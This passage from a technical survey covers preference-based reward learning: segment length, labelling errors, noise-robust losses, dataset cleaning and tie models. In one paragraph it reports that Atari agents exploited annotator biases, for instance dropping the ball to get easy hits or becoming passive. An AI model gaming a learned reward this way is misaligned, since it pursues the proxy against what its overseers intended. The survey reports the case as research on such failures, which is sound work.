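The experiments used runs of 100 steps, each divided into between 1 and 100 segments, with a maximum reward of 0.5 per step. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, the shortfall grew very rapidly as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. But each algorithm trained for 30,000 runs, so the agent received 600,000 answers with 20 segments per run and only 30,000 with one. The results therefore show that shorter segments help when there is no limit on the number of answers, but not how many answers a project should collect.

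#### Counting answers instead of runs

A later paper makes it possible to estimate this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the theory to rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. They prove that in the hardest cases the total shortfall over K runs grows at least as fast as

exp(H r_max / 2m) d √(Km)

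Dividing this by K gives the average shortfall per run. Since K runs produce Km answers, the number of answers needed for a given average shortfall grows as m² exp(H r_max / m). The table applies this to a 20-step run with a maximum reward of 0.5 per step.

| Segments per run | Steps per segment | Factor in the shortfall | Answers needed, compared with five segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 148 | 119 times as many |
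| 2 | 10 | 12.2 | 3.2 times as many |
| 5 | 4 | 2.7 | The same |
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 times as many |
| 20 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.6 times as many |

Very short segments need more answers because their totals are close to zero. A single step worth 0.5 gets a thumbs up 62% of the time, not much more than the 50% for a step worth zero. The best length in this example is about four steps, where the largest possible total is 2. These figures come from a lower bound, so a real algorithm might need more answers, and its best length could differ.

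Liu and colleagues also allow an algorithm to look at each finished run and decide where to cut it. They find that equal segments give the best guarantee. If a run has ten steps, each worth up to 1, cutting it into segments of nine and one makes the main factor in the bound more than five times as large as cutting it into two segments of five, because the nine-step segment can have a more extreme total. This is only an upper bound, so choosing where to cut could still help in practice, for example by cutting just before and after a stumble.

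The exponential penalty is less serious for comparisons than for thumbs-up-or-down ratings. In a comparison, only the gap between the two clips matters. If they are worth 10 and 9, people choose the better one only 73% of the time, so the answer is still informative. Long clips are a problem when one agent is better at almost every step, because the gap then grows with clip length.

### With viewing time fixed

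Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, ask which length is best when the annotator can watch only a fixed number of steps. Their method adjusts the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that an annotator judges a clip by its reward plus a guess about how the current policy will perform afterwards. This is less demanding than regret, which requires the annotator to know what the best policy would do. The error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

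[1 / (1 − γ)] √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the number of steps in a segment.
- N is the number of steps the annotator watches before each update of the policy.
- γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.
- ν is the largest possible error in the annotator's guess about the future.

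The first term grows with L because there are fewer segments when each one is longer. The second term shrinks as L grows because a longer segment puts the guess further into the future, where it counts for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, ν is 5, δ is 0.05 and N is 10,000. The bound is 5.2 for single steps, 1.3 for segments of 34 steps, and 1.9 for segments of 100. With the other values unchanged, the best length is about 21 steps if N is 1,000, 34 if it is 10,000, and 46 if it is 100,000. Each tenfold increase in viewing raises the best length by only 12 or 13 steps.

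On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the best segment length also increased with the amount of viewing. Assmus and colleagues tried lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 training runs. In another experiment, they compared segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps with methods that use whole trajectories. When the trajectories were longest, at least one segment length gave the best result on each of the three robots they tested.

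These experiments favour short segments in two ways. First, a program gave all the answers, and it judged what would happen after each clip from the rest of the recorded run, which a person wouldn't have seen. Second, shorter segments got more answers. The method needs a measure of how much better one clip is than another, so the program judged each pair 50 times, and the share of answers on each side gave the size of the gap. With 1,000-step trajectories, the two main rival methods used 45 pairs per update, or 225,000 answers over 100 updates. Showing the same number of steps in 5-step segments takes 9,000 pairs per update, or 45 million answers over 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

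### With the number of answers fixed

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, instead kept the number of answers the same and varied the segment length. Their method learns a separate reward model from each annotator, called a teacher. For a simulated Cheetah robot, the teachers were two programs, one that preferred fast running and one that preferred slower, energy-efficient running. Each gave 300 answers, whether the segments were 50 steps, 35 steps or a single step long.

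Agents trained on the shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps of experience. Agents trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. The method still worked reasonably well with shorter segments, so they hurt performance less than the 2017 results might suggest. This may be because speed and effort can be measured at every step, so a program can judge a single step without knowing what came before.

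The paper suggests that longer segments may have provided more context. The programs didn't need context to answer, so any benefit must have come from what the reward model learned. A likely explanation is that longer segments gave it more behaviour to learn from, since 300 pairs of 50-step segments contain 30,000 steps and 300 pairs of single steps contain only 600. Segment length also mattered more than choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about.

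Fifty-step segments are practical for people to judge. In a separate test, two of the researchers each answered 200 questions about them in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds per answer. They knew the task and the method, so other people might take longer.

### Sentences and whole responses

Annotators usually compare whole language model responses. Knox and colleagues count these as segments of length 1, because training treats the whole response as one action. If each word counts as a step, the same response is a trajectory of perhaps several hundred steps, and the annotator gives one judgment for all of them.

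Comparing single sentences instead of whole responses reduces the amount of reading, but not necessarily the number of comparisons. Suppose the rewards of sentences vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a false claim lowers a sentence's reward by a further 1. Annotators comparing a sentence that contains the claim with one that doesn't will prefer the one without it about 68% of the time. If the sentences are part of ten-sentence responses, annotators will prefer the response without the claim only about 58% of the time, because the other sentences also affect their choice. Detecting the claim's effect then takes about five times as many comparisons that include it, but a pair of whole responses is ten times as likely to include it. Whole responses therefore require about half as many comparisons but five times as much reading. A reward model that had already learned to score the other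 sentences would narrow the difference in reading.

Assmus and colleagues tested sentence comparisons by training GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. The whole-response methods used the eight resulting pairs. SP3O split the continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random. A separate program scored the toxicity of both items in a pair and labeled the less toxic one as preferred if the scores differed by at least 0.05.

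With continuations of up to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), SP3O, which compares sentences, worked about as well as P3O, the whole-response method it extends. Both did better than Online DPO, another whole-response method. At 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the whole-response methods slowed down. Longer continuations contain more sentences, so SP3O received more answers from the same amount of text. If each continuation had four sentences, SP3O would have about 32 pairs per training step instead of eight, or 64,000 instead of 16,000 over the full 2,000 steps, before discarding close pairs.

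Toxicity is unusually easy to judge one sentence at a time. A sentence can be insulting whatever comes before it, so the program could compare sentences that answered different prompts. But people can't judge which of two sentences is the more relevant answer if they answer different questions. Other faults are visible only in the whole response. Two sentences may each sound reasonable but contradict each other, or a medical answer may leave out a warning.

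Comparing two possible next steps after the same beginning avoids some of these problems. Assmus and colleagues note that several earlier segment methods require both segments to start from the same state, which isn't possible in some environments. Starting from the same state is easy with text, because a model can be given the first two steps of a mathematical solution and asked for two versions of the third. The annotator then has the context and knows which step to judge. If annotators only compare complete ten-step solutions, an error in step 3 lowers the scores of the other nine steps too.

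## Labelling errors

A wrong label does more harm than a missing one because it cancels some of the correct labels' effect on the reward model. If annotators reverse 10% of their answers at random, they need about 1.6 times as many comparisons to measure the reward gap between evenly matched items as they would without the errors. When people prefer one item 95% of the time, they need about four times as many. Extra labels can make up for random errors, but not for errors that are always biased in the same direction.

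### Slips, uncertainty and bias

A slip is an answer the annotator didn't mean to give, such as one caused by pressing the wrong key. It can happen on any pair, however obvious. Uncertainty mainly affects close pairs. For example, someone who watches Cheetah run at 2.0 metres per second and then at 2.1 may well pick the slower clip. A bias is a habit that pushes answers in one direction, such as judging only the end of a clip.

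Suppose clip A has a total reward of 10 but earns only 1 in its final half-second, while clip B has a total reward of 6 but earns 3 in its final half-second. The difference in total reward is 4, so annotators who judge the whole clip choose A 98% of the time. If they mistakenly give the opposite answer 10% of the time, they still choose A 89% of the time. Annotators who judge only the end see a difference of −2 and choose A just 12% of the time. More labels from them only make the reward model more likely to score B above A.

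Uncertainty does the least harm, because the Bradley–Terry model accounts for it and uses the share of answers favouring each trajectory to estimate how much better one is than the other. Aouad and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from an error-free judge's answers. The improvement still followed the same slow curve, with a slightly looser fit. Their theory also predicts this curve with uncertain labels, but only for larger numbers of comparisons.

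### What slips cost

Let p be the probability that the annotator really prefers A, and ε the error rate. The probability that the recorded label favours A is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

This probability can only range from ε to 1 − ε, so it responds less to changes in the reward gap. Its slope with respect to the gap is (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p). The Fisher information in a two-outcome answer is the square of that slope divided by q(1 − q):

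information = (1 − 2ε)² p²(1 − p)² / [q(1 − q)]

With no errors, this reduces to p(1 − p). For an even pair, p and q are both 1/2, and errors reduce the information from 1/4 to (1 − 2ε)²/4. The number of labels needed therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

Labelling errors remove a larger share of the information from lopsided pairs. If p is 0.95 and ε is 0.1, q is 0.86 and the information falls from 0.0475 to 0.012, so the same precision takes about four times as many labels. The table shows this factor for other cases.

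| Error rate | Even pair | 73% prefer the better item | 95% prefer it | 99% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 10 | 46 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 7.7 | 29 | 134 |

When one item is much better than another, the only evidence of how much better is how rarely people choose the worse one. If people prefer the better item 95% of the time, 5 answers in 100 favour the worse item. If they also give the opposite of their intended answer 10% of the time, that number rises to 14, and about two thirds of those are mistakes.

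Slips matter much less if the reward model only has to learn which item is better. In the same example, a majority vote of three answers is right about 95% of the time, as often as a single answer without slips.

These factors apply when the fitting procedure is given the error rate. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would treat the 86% as if it contained no errors and infer a gap of 1.8 instead of 2.9. With 10% slips, the better item never gets more than 90% of the answers, so a fit that treats each pair separately can't infer a gap above 2.2, however large the real one is.

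### The 10% allowance

Christiano and colleagues built a correction into the 2017 reward model. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people's chance of making a mistake doesn't fall to zero when one clip is obviously better. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this corresponds to an error rate of 5%. Ibarz and colleagues, who kept the correction, write it as

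P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

where P is the Bradley–Terry prediction and P′ replaces it in the cross-entropy loss.

With the allowance for labelling errors, P′ never falls below 5%, so a wrong label can add at most −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. Without it, a wrong label on a pair with a predicted gap of 10 adds 10. The allowance has an even larger effect on the slope of the loss, which drives training. At a predicted gap of 5, it takes 148 correct labels to balance the slope from one wrong label without the allowance, and 17 with it. At a gap of 10, it takes about 22,000 without the allowance and 19 with it, and 19 is the maximum at any gap.

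Label smoothing looks similar but adjusts the label instead of the prediction, replacing 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. This discourages the reward model from predicting any answer with more than 95% confidence, but a wrong label still has almost its full effect when one trajectory is clearly better.

### Human labels compared with synthetic ones

Human labels were at worst half as useful as synthetic labels on the 2017 robot tasks, and often about 60% as useful on Atari. If labelling errors on evenly matched pairs were the only cause, the error rate would be 15% on the robot tasks and 11% on Atari.

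Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 10% in their own human experiments. Mistakes on pairs where one clip is clearly better could account for the difference, but Christiano and colleagues suggest two other causes. Contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent with each other, and they worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the game.

To isolate the effect of labelling mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues had the program mislabel a fixed share of pairs. Error rates like those of their annotators made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Informative pairs are rare in that game, so a few mistakes may outweigh them.

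The annotators also had biases. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes earned more of the learned reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also seemed to favour clips in which the agent explored in particular directions, which was meant to help but trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced these behaviours.

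A bias can also be useful. On Enduro, it helped that labellers preferred progress towards passing cars. On Ant, human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because labellers had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright.

### B-Pref's simulated teachers

Lee and colleagues built *B-Pref* partly to test how algorithms cope with imperfect answers. Its programs, called teachers, all start from the true reward. One of them answers perfectly, and each of the others has a single flaw:

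- Oracle, the perfect teacher, always prefers the clip with the higher total.
- Stoc chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it is often wrong on close pairs.
- Mistake reverses the correct answer 10% of the time.
- Myopic gives each time step 0.9 times the weight of the next one. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps have more than half the total weight.

Two more teachers, Skip and Equal, decline some comparisons or call ties.

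PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. The Stoc result doesn't contradict Aouad and colleagues, who used up to 300,000 labels. The walking tasks in *B-Pref* used at most 2,000, so random errors were much less likely to average out.

Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing with PEBBLE on Walker, using 500 labels from the Mistake teacher, and found only marginal gains across five runs. They describe their smoothing as following the 2017 and 2018 papers, but those papers adjusted the prediction rather than the label, so the experiment doesn't show that the original allowance for labelling errors fails.

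In later experiments in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), PEBBLE's return on Walker fell from 877 with the Oracle teacher to 763 with the Myopic teacher, but barely changed on Quadruped or Button Press. A robot that walks well at the end of a clip has usually walked well throughout, so a teacher who sees only the end still picks the right clip. Seeing only the end could do more harm when judging a backflip if the clip ends with the landing.

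### How RIME filters labels

RIME is a version of PEBBLE that tries to find wrong labels and remove or reverse them. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn the patterns that most examples share before they memorise the exceptions. Early in training, a label to which the reward model assigns a very low probability is therefore probably wrong.

The filter looks at each label's loss, −ln P(label). Cheng and colleagues prove that if every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, every reversed label has a loss of at least

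−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, for example, the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%. Every reversed label then has a probability below 10% and a loss above 2.35. RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the last update, then sorts the labels:

1. It keeps labels whose loss is below the threshold plus a safety margin. The margin shrinks from three standard deviations of the loss to one during training. Without it, the filter would reject correct labels about new behaviour that the reward model hasn't learned to judge.
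2. It reverses labels whose loss is above 3 ln 10, or 6.9, which means that the model gives them a probability below 1 in 1,000.
3. It leaves out the rest.

A randomly initialised reward model would be a poor filter, so before any labels arrive, RIME trains the model to predict the bonus that PEBBLE gives the robot for exploring.

The table shows results with 30% of synthetic labels reversed, measured by return for the walking tasks and by the percentage of successful attempts for the other two. "Dropping high losses" is an older method that discards up to 30% of the labels.

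| Method | Walker, 1,000 labels | Quadruped, 4,000 | Button Press, 20,000 | Hammer, 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE, dropping high losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Even the simpler filter helped a lot, while label smoothing again did almost nothing. But filtering isn't always useful. RIME and PEBBLE did equally well on Cheetah, averaged over five error rates up to 30%.

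Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of labels, which allows a rough check of the (1 − 2ε)² rule. Under this rule, the number of labels needed should increase 1.8 times when the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, and 4 times when it rises from 10% to 30%. Doubling the labels should therefore make up for the first increase in error rate but not the second.

| Task | 10% errors | 20% errors, twice the labels | 30% errors, twice the labels |
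|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 909 | 894 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 484 | 477 | 301 |
| Button Press | 99.9% | 93.4% | 80.0% |

The two walking tasks fit this closely, but Button Press fits less well. Results varied a lot between runs, so the close match may be partly luck.

In a test with people, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for Hopper's backflip. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a hand-written reward. RIME still learned to do repeated backflips from these labels and did much better than PEBBLE. If 40% of the answers had been slips on even pairs, the 100 labels would have carried as much information as four correct ones, which is hard to reconcile with RIME's success. More likely, many of the disagreements concerned close pairs, or qualities of a flip that the hand-written reward missed.

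### Reward models for language

Wrong labels can have little effect on the accuracy of a language-model reward model even when they change its scores considerably. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two models on Anthropic's comparisons with up to 50% of the labels reversed. With 10% reversed, held-out accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. The average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving at an error rate of 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion.

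Slips shrink the fitted gap between closely matched items by a factor of 1 − 2ε, even with unlimited labels. If every gap shrinks equally, the ranking stays the same, so a smaller difference is not necessarily a problem. But Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses, and scored the choices with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The gain from choosing shrank as more labels were reversed. With 50% reversed, there was no gain, although that reward model's own scores still rose with the number of responses. It had partly learned to give longer responses higher scores.

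The effect of labelling errors depends as much on which labels are wrong as on how many. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, while reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it. This is consistent with the finding that random errors remove a larger share of the information from clear pairs, because close pairs carry more information to begin with. Reversing every close pair is also a systematic error, so collecting more labels would not have averaged it out.

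Other experiments found a gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes 8-billion-parameter reward models, based on Llama 3.1, that were trained with different shares of random labels. The average benchmark score fell from 84% with the original labels to 53%, close to chance, when every label was random. Scores on safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% in all the other conditions, perhaps because the safe answer is usually obvious.

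The share of wrong labels in real datasets is disputed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most annotation, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports estimates of up to nearly 50% for public datasets. The higher figures probably count some differences of opinion as errors.

### Robust losses for direct preference optimisation

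Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its reward for a response is β ln(π/π₀), where π is the response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and β sets the scale. The difference between the two responses' rewards goes into the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so wrong labels affect DPO much as they affect a reward model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports experiments in which DPO's results got steadily worse as the share of reversed labels rose.

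If the error rate is known, there are several ways to correct for it. Conservative DPO (2023) uses label smoothing. Robust DPO (2024) instead subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 10%, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite answer. Averaged over random labelling errors, it equals the loss correct labels would have given. But dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies chance variation, and at ε = 50%, where the labels contain no information, the divisor is zero.

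A single error rate is a crude assumption, because people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss with a different error rate for each pair. Luo and colleagues point out that this works reliably only if the model of how errors arise is correct. Pan, Yang and colleagues note in *CleanRM* (2026) that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine how error rates vary, so they use a small set of carefully checked labels to estimate the rates. Their method is for ratings of single responses, such as likes, but the same problem arises with comparisons.

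Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own weight w, and predict its label with probability

wP + (1 − w)(1 − P)

where P is the model's probability for the label as recorded. A weight of 1 trusts the label, 1/2 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO, and a penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model strongly contradicts the label. With 10% to 30% of labels reversed, the method's win rate didn't fall as errors increased, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. One possible reason is that the original labels already contained mistakes.

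They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose the true reward gap Δ is known exactly and a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. The best guess about whether it was reversed is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. Finding every reversed label among n comparisons requires gaps of at least about ln n, or 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons.

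Filtering is harder at a more realistic error rate. If 10% of labels are slips, a label for the worse item is more likely to be a slip than an honest answer only when people prefer the better item more than 90% of the time. If they prefer it 73% of the time, about three quarters of the labels for the worse item are honest answers, and a filter that removes them discards evidence that the gap between the items is small.

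### When cleaning beats collecting

The (1 − 2ε)² rule gives a rough estimate of how much cleaning a dataset is worth. For even pairs, correcting every labelling error in a dataset with a 10% error rate is worth as much as collecting 56% more labels. At a 30% error rate, it is worth as much as adding more than five times the original number of labels. Cleaning therefore has a clear advantage over collecting more labels when the error rate is high, provided the errors can be found.

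Asking the same question again is an inefficient way to find labelling errors. If an annotator answers each evenly matched pair three times and the program takes the majority, a 10% error rate falls to 2.8%, and each pair provides 89% of the information in an error-free answer instead of 64%. One answer on each of three different pairs would provide 192% in total. Even at a 30% error rate, three different pairs provide 48%, compared with 32% for one pair asked three times.

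A good filter can help more than doubling the number of labels. With 30% of labels wrong on Walker, RIME reached a return of 493 with 500 labels, while PEBBLE reached 431 with 1,000. On Button Press, RIME succeeded 39% of the time with 10,000 labels, and PEBBLE 22% of the time with 20,000. On Quadruped, the two methods performed about equally. However, the Mistake teacher suits this kind of filter because it doesn't treat close pairs differently from others, so every label that contradicts the true reward is an error.

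Real datasets are less favourable. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. It used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the cleaned data, and a separate reward model scored the trained models' responses. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
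| None | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Remove pairs if most of six reward models disagree | 7.3 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Remove pairs only if all six disagree | 6.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Remove pairs if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that improved the score on all four datasets. Cleaning raised the score in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Reversing labels was usually worse than removing them, which makes sense if the filter is often wrong. If 70% of the suspect labels are errors, reversing them all leaves 30% of them wrong.

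Some of the differences are hard to attribute to label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs on which all six reward models disagreed with the label roughly halved the score, but removing those pairs and many more raised it by a third. Scores may simply vary a lot between training runs. Two methods that selected varied or complex prompts without checking the labels also improved the score on three of the four datasets.

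The winning method also depends on outside labels, because the six reward models were already trained on other preference data. Their vote therefore adds information from that data as well as removing errors. A project that already has good reward models for its task can easily use them this way, but one that is teaching something new can't.

Without such help, removing doubtful labels is risky. When Stiennon and colleagues removed low-confidence answers from real data, their reward model got worse. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recommends considering removal because noisier labels led to worse and less predictable results in its simulations. But those simulations compared cleaner labels with noisier ones, and filtering also leaves a project with fewer labels.

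Annotators may not be able to correct their own mistakes either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if they had chosen it. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some wrote detailed reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so annotators might catch more mistakes in a review that did.

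Neither filtering nor collecting more labels reliably fixes bias, because the predictions of a reward model that has learned the bias will match the biased labels. Someone has to check the labels against the intended goal. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets that Yeh and Li used. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, but people found it only when they inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

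## Ties and pairs that cannot be compared

An annotator who picks neither trajectory may find the two equally good, or may be unable to judge between them. A tie is evidence that the reward gap is small, but "can't tell" is no evidence of its size. A project that mixes up the two answers, or makes annotators choose every time, may need more labels to reach the same quality.

### "Tie" and "can't tell"

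Christiano and colleagues had their contractors press one key for "tie" when two clips looked about the same, and another for "can't tell" when they didn't understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. Both answers were common in the pendulum task. Contractors answered "tie" if the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and often answered "can't tell" if it had swung off the side of the screen.

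You can usually tell a tie from a pair that cannot be compared by imagining a slight improvement to one item. If two clips are tied, making one a little better should settle the choice. But someone who can't read Python still won't be able to choose between two programs after one is made slightly faster.

Dropping the pairs that people can't judge keeps guesses out of the data, but it can leave the reward model with no evidence about some situations. If contractors always pressed "can't tell" when the pendulum was off-screen, for example, the policy might learn to keep it there. The instructions partly prevented this by telling contractors to prefer a visible, upright pendulum to one they couldn't see.

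### Four ways to handle a tie

Suppose an annotator thinks that A and B are equally good. A project can do one of four things:

- **Discard the pair.** The reward model never learns that the two items are close.
- **Force a choice.** The annotator has to pick one, perhaps at random, and the reward model treats the answer like any other.
- **Record half and half.** The label gives each item a weight of 1/2 in the cross-entropy loss.
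- **Model the tie.** The reward model predicts three outcomes, with a separate probability for a tie.

The 2017 and 2018 studies labeled a tie between trajectories A and B as a 50% preference for each. For such a label, the slope of the loss with respect to A's total predicted reward is P − 1/2, where P is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A. If A totals 3 and B totals 2, P is 73% and the slope is 0.23. Training on this label therefore lowers A's total and raises B's until they are equal. One update with a step size of 0.1 changes the totals to about 2.98 and 2.02.

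If the annotator picks at random on a true tie, the slope is P − 1 half the time and P the other half, which averages to P − 1/2. Forcing a choice therefore also pulls the totals together on average, but it adds random noise, so more labels are needed to average it out.

A half-and-half label is the same whether both items are good or both are bad. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) separates these cases using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and can choose "Tie" or "Tie (both bad)". The method adds an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero, and predicts more "both bad" votes when both real chatbots have low scores. This gives the scores a zero point, which ordinary comparisons can't provide.

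### Why ties raise the training loss

The loss for a half-and-half label is

−½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P)

The loss on a tie is smallest when P is 1/2, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693. Even a perfect reward model, which predicts every other label correctly and with certainty, has an average loss of 0.693 times the share of ties.

Suppose 60% of the labels in one game are ties, and the reward model's loss is 0.45. The lowest possible loss is 0.42, so the fit is nearly perfect. In another game, 10% of the labels are ties and the loss is 0.25. The fit is much worse there despite the lower loss, because the lowest possible loss is 0.07.

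Ibarz and colleagues compared their reward models' loss with this minimum. The loss was fairly close to the minimum on BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and 50% to 100% above it on Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest. It was a much larger multiple of the minimum on Enduro, partly because Enduro had so few ties that the minimum was close to zero, where even a small excess is a large multiple.

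### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, so statisticians have extended it. In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed that judges call a tie when the difference they perceive is too small to be sure of. If Δ is the reward gap, A's total minus B's, their model gives

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + τe^(−Δ))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + τe^Δ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

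The threshold τ is at least 1 and sets how common ties are. When τ is 1, there are no ties and the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. When τ is 3, the smallest difference that produces a choice is ln 3, or about 1.1 units of reward.

In 1970, Davidson started from a different requirement. If A's total is one unit higher than B's, A should win e times as often as B, whether or not ties are allowed. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

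P(A preferred) = e^(Δ/2) / S

P(B preferred) = e^(−Δ/2) / S

P(tie) = 2ν / S, where S = e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν

Here ν sets how common ties are, and S makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the predictions when τ is 3 and ν is 1. With either value, evenly matched pairs tie half the time.

| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
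| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 5 | 98%, 1.8%, 0.2% | 85%, 14%, 0.6% |

As the gap grows, ties become rare much faster in the Rao–Kupper model than in the Davidson model. The two models also give different estimates of the gap from the same answers. If 71% of answers favor A, 25% are ties and 4% favor B, the gap is 2 in the Rao–Kupper model with τ at 3. In the Davidson model, the gap is 2.8 because A won about 16 times as often as B.

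According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Davidson's model separates the question of whether there is a tie from the question of which item wins if there isn't one. Rao and Kupper's model puts all three outcomes (a win for either item, or a tie) on one scale with two cut-off points, so the threshold that sets those points affects both questions.

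Davidson's model is also closely related to the half-and-half label. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that fitting the model requires only each item's wins plus half its ties, and the total number of ties. If every item is compared with every other equally often, the model ranks the items in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie, but few preference datasets are this balanced.

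### What each treatment does to the fit

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if people really follow the Rao–Kupper model but have to choose every time. They assume that people choose at random when they see a tie. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit then gives a gap of

Δ + ln[(2τ + (1 + τ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + τ² + 2τe^(−Δ))]

The estimated gap is always closer to zero than the true gap, by at most ln[(1 + τ²)/(2τ)], which is 0.51 when τ is 3. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives the same estimate, while discarding ties exaggerates the gap.

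The table compares the four treatments when τ is 3. Information is the Fisher information per question asked, so doubling it halves the number of labels needed. The figures apply when the analyst knows τ and corrects for any distortion of the gap.

| Treatment | Fitted gap when the true gap is 2 | Information, gap of 0 | Information, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the tie | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
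| Record half and half | 1.6 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Discard the pair | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Force a choice, made at random | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Counting each tie as half a win for each item keeps nearly all the information, even though it ignores the tie model. Discarding ties loses no information when the items are exactly equal, because a tie gives no evidence about which item is better when the gap is very small. But at a gap of 2, discarding ties loses about 70% of the information, because they were most of the evidence that the gap wasn't larger.

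If the Davidson model is correct instead, discarding ties gives the right reward gap. Counting each tie as half a win for each trajectory makes every gap exactly half its true size when ν = 1, which does no harm if the program rescales the rewards anyway.

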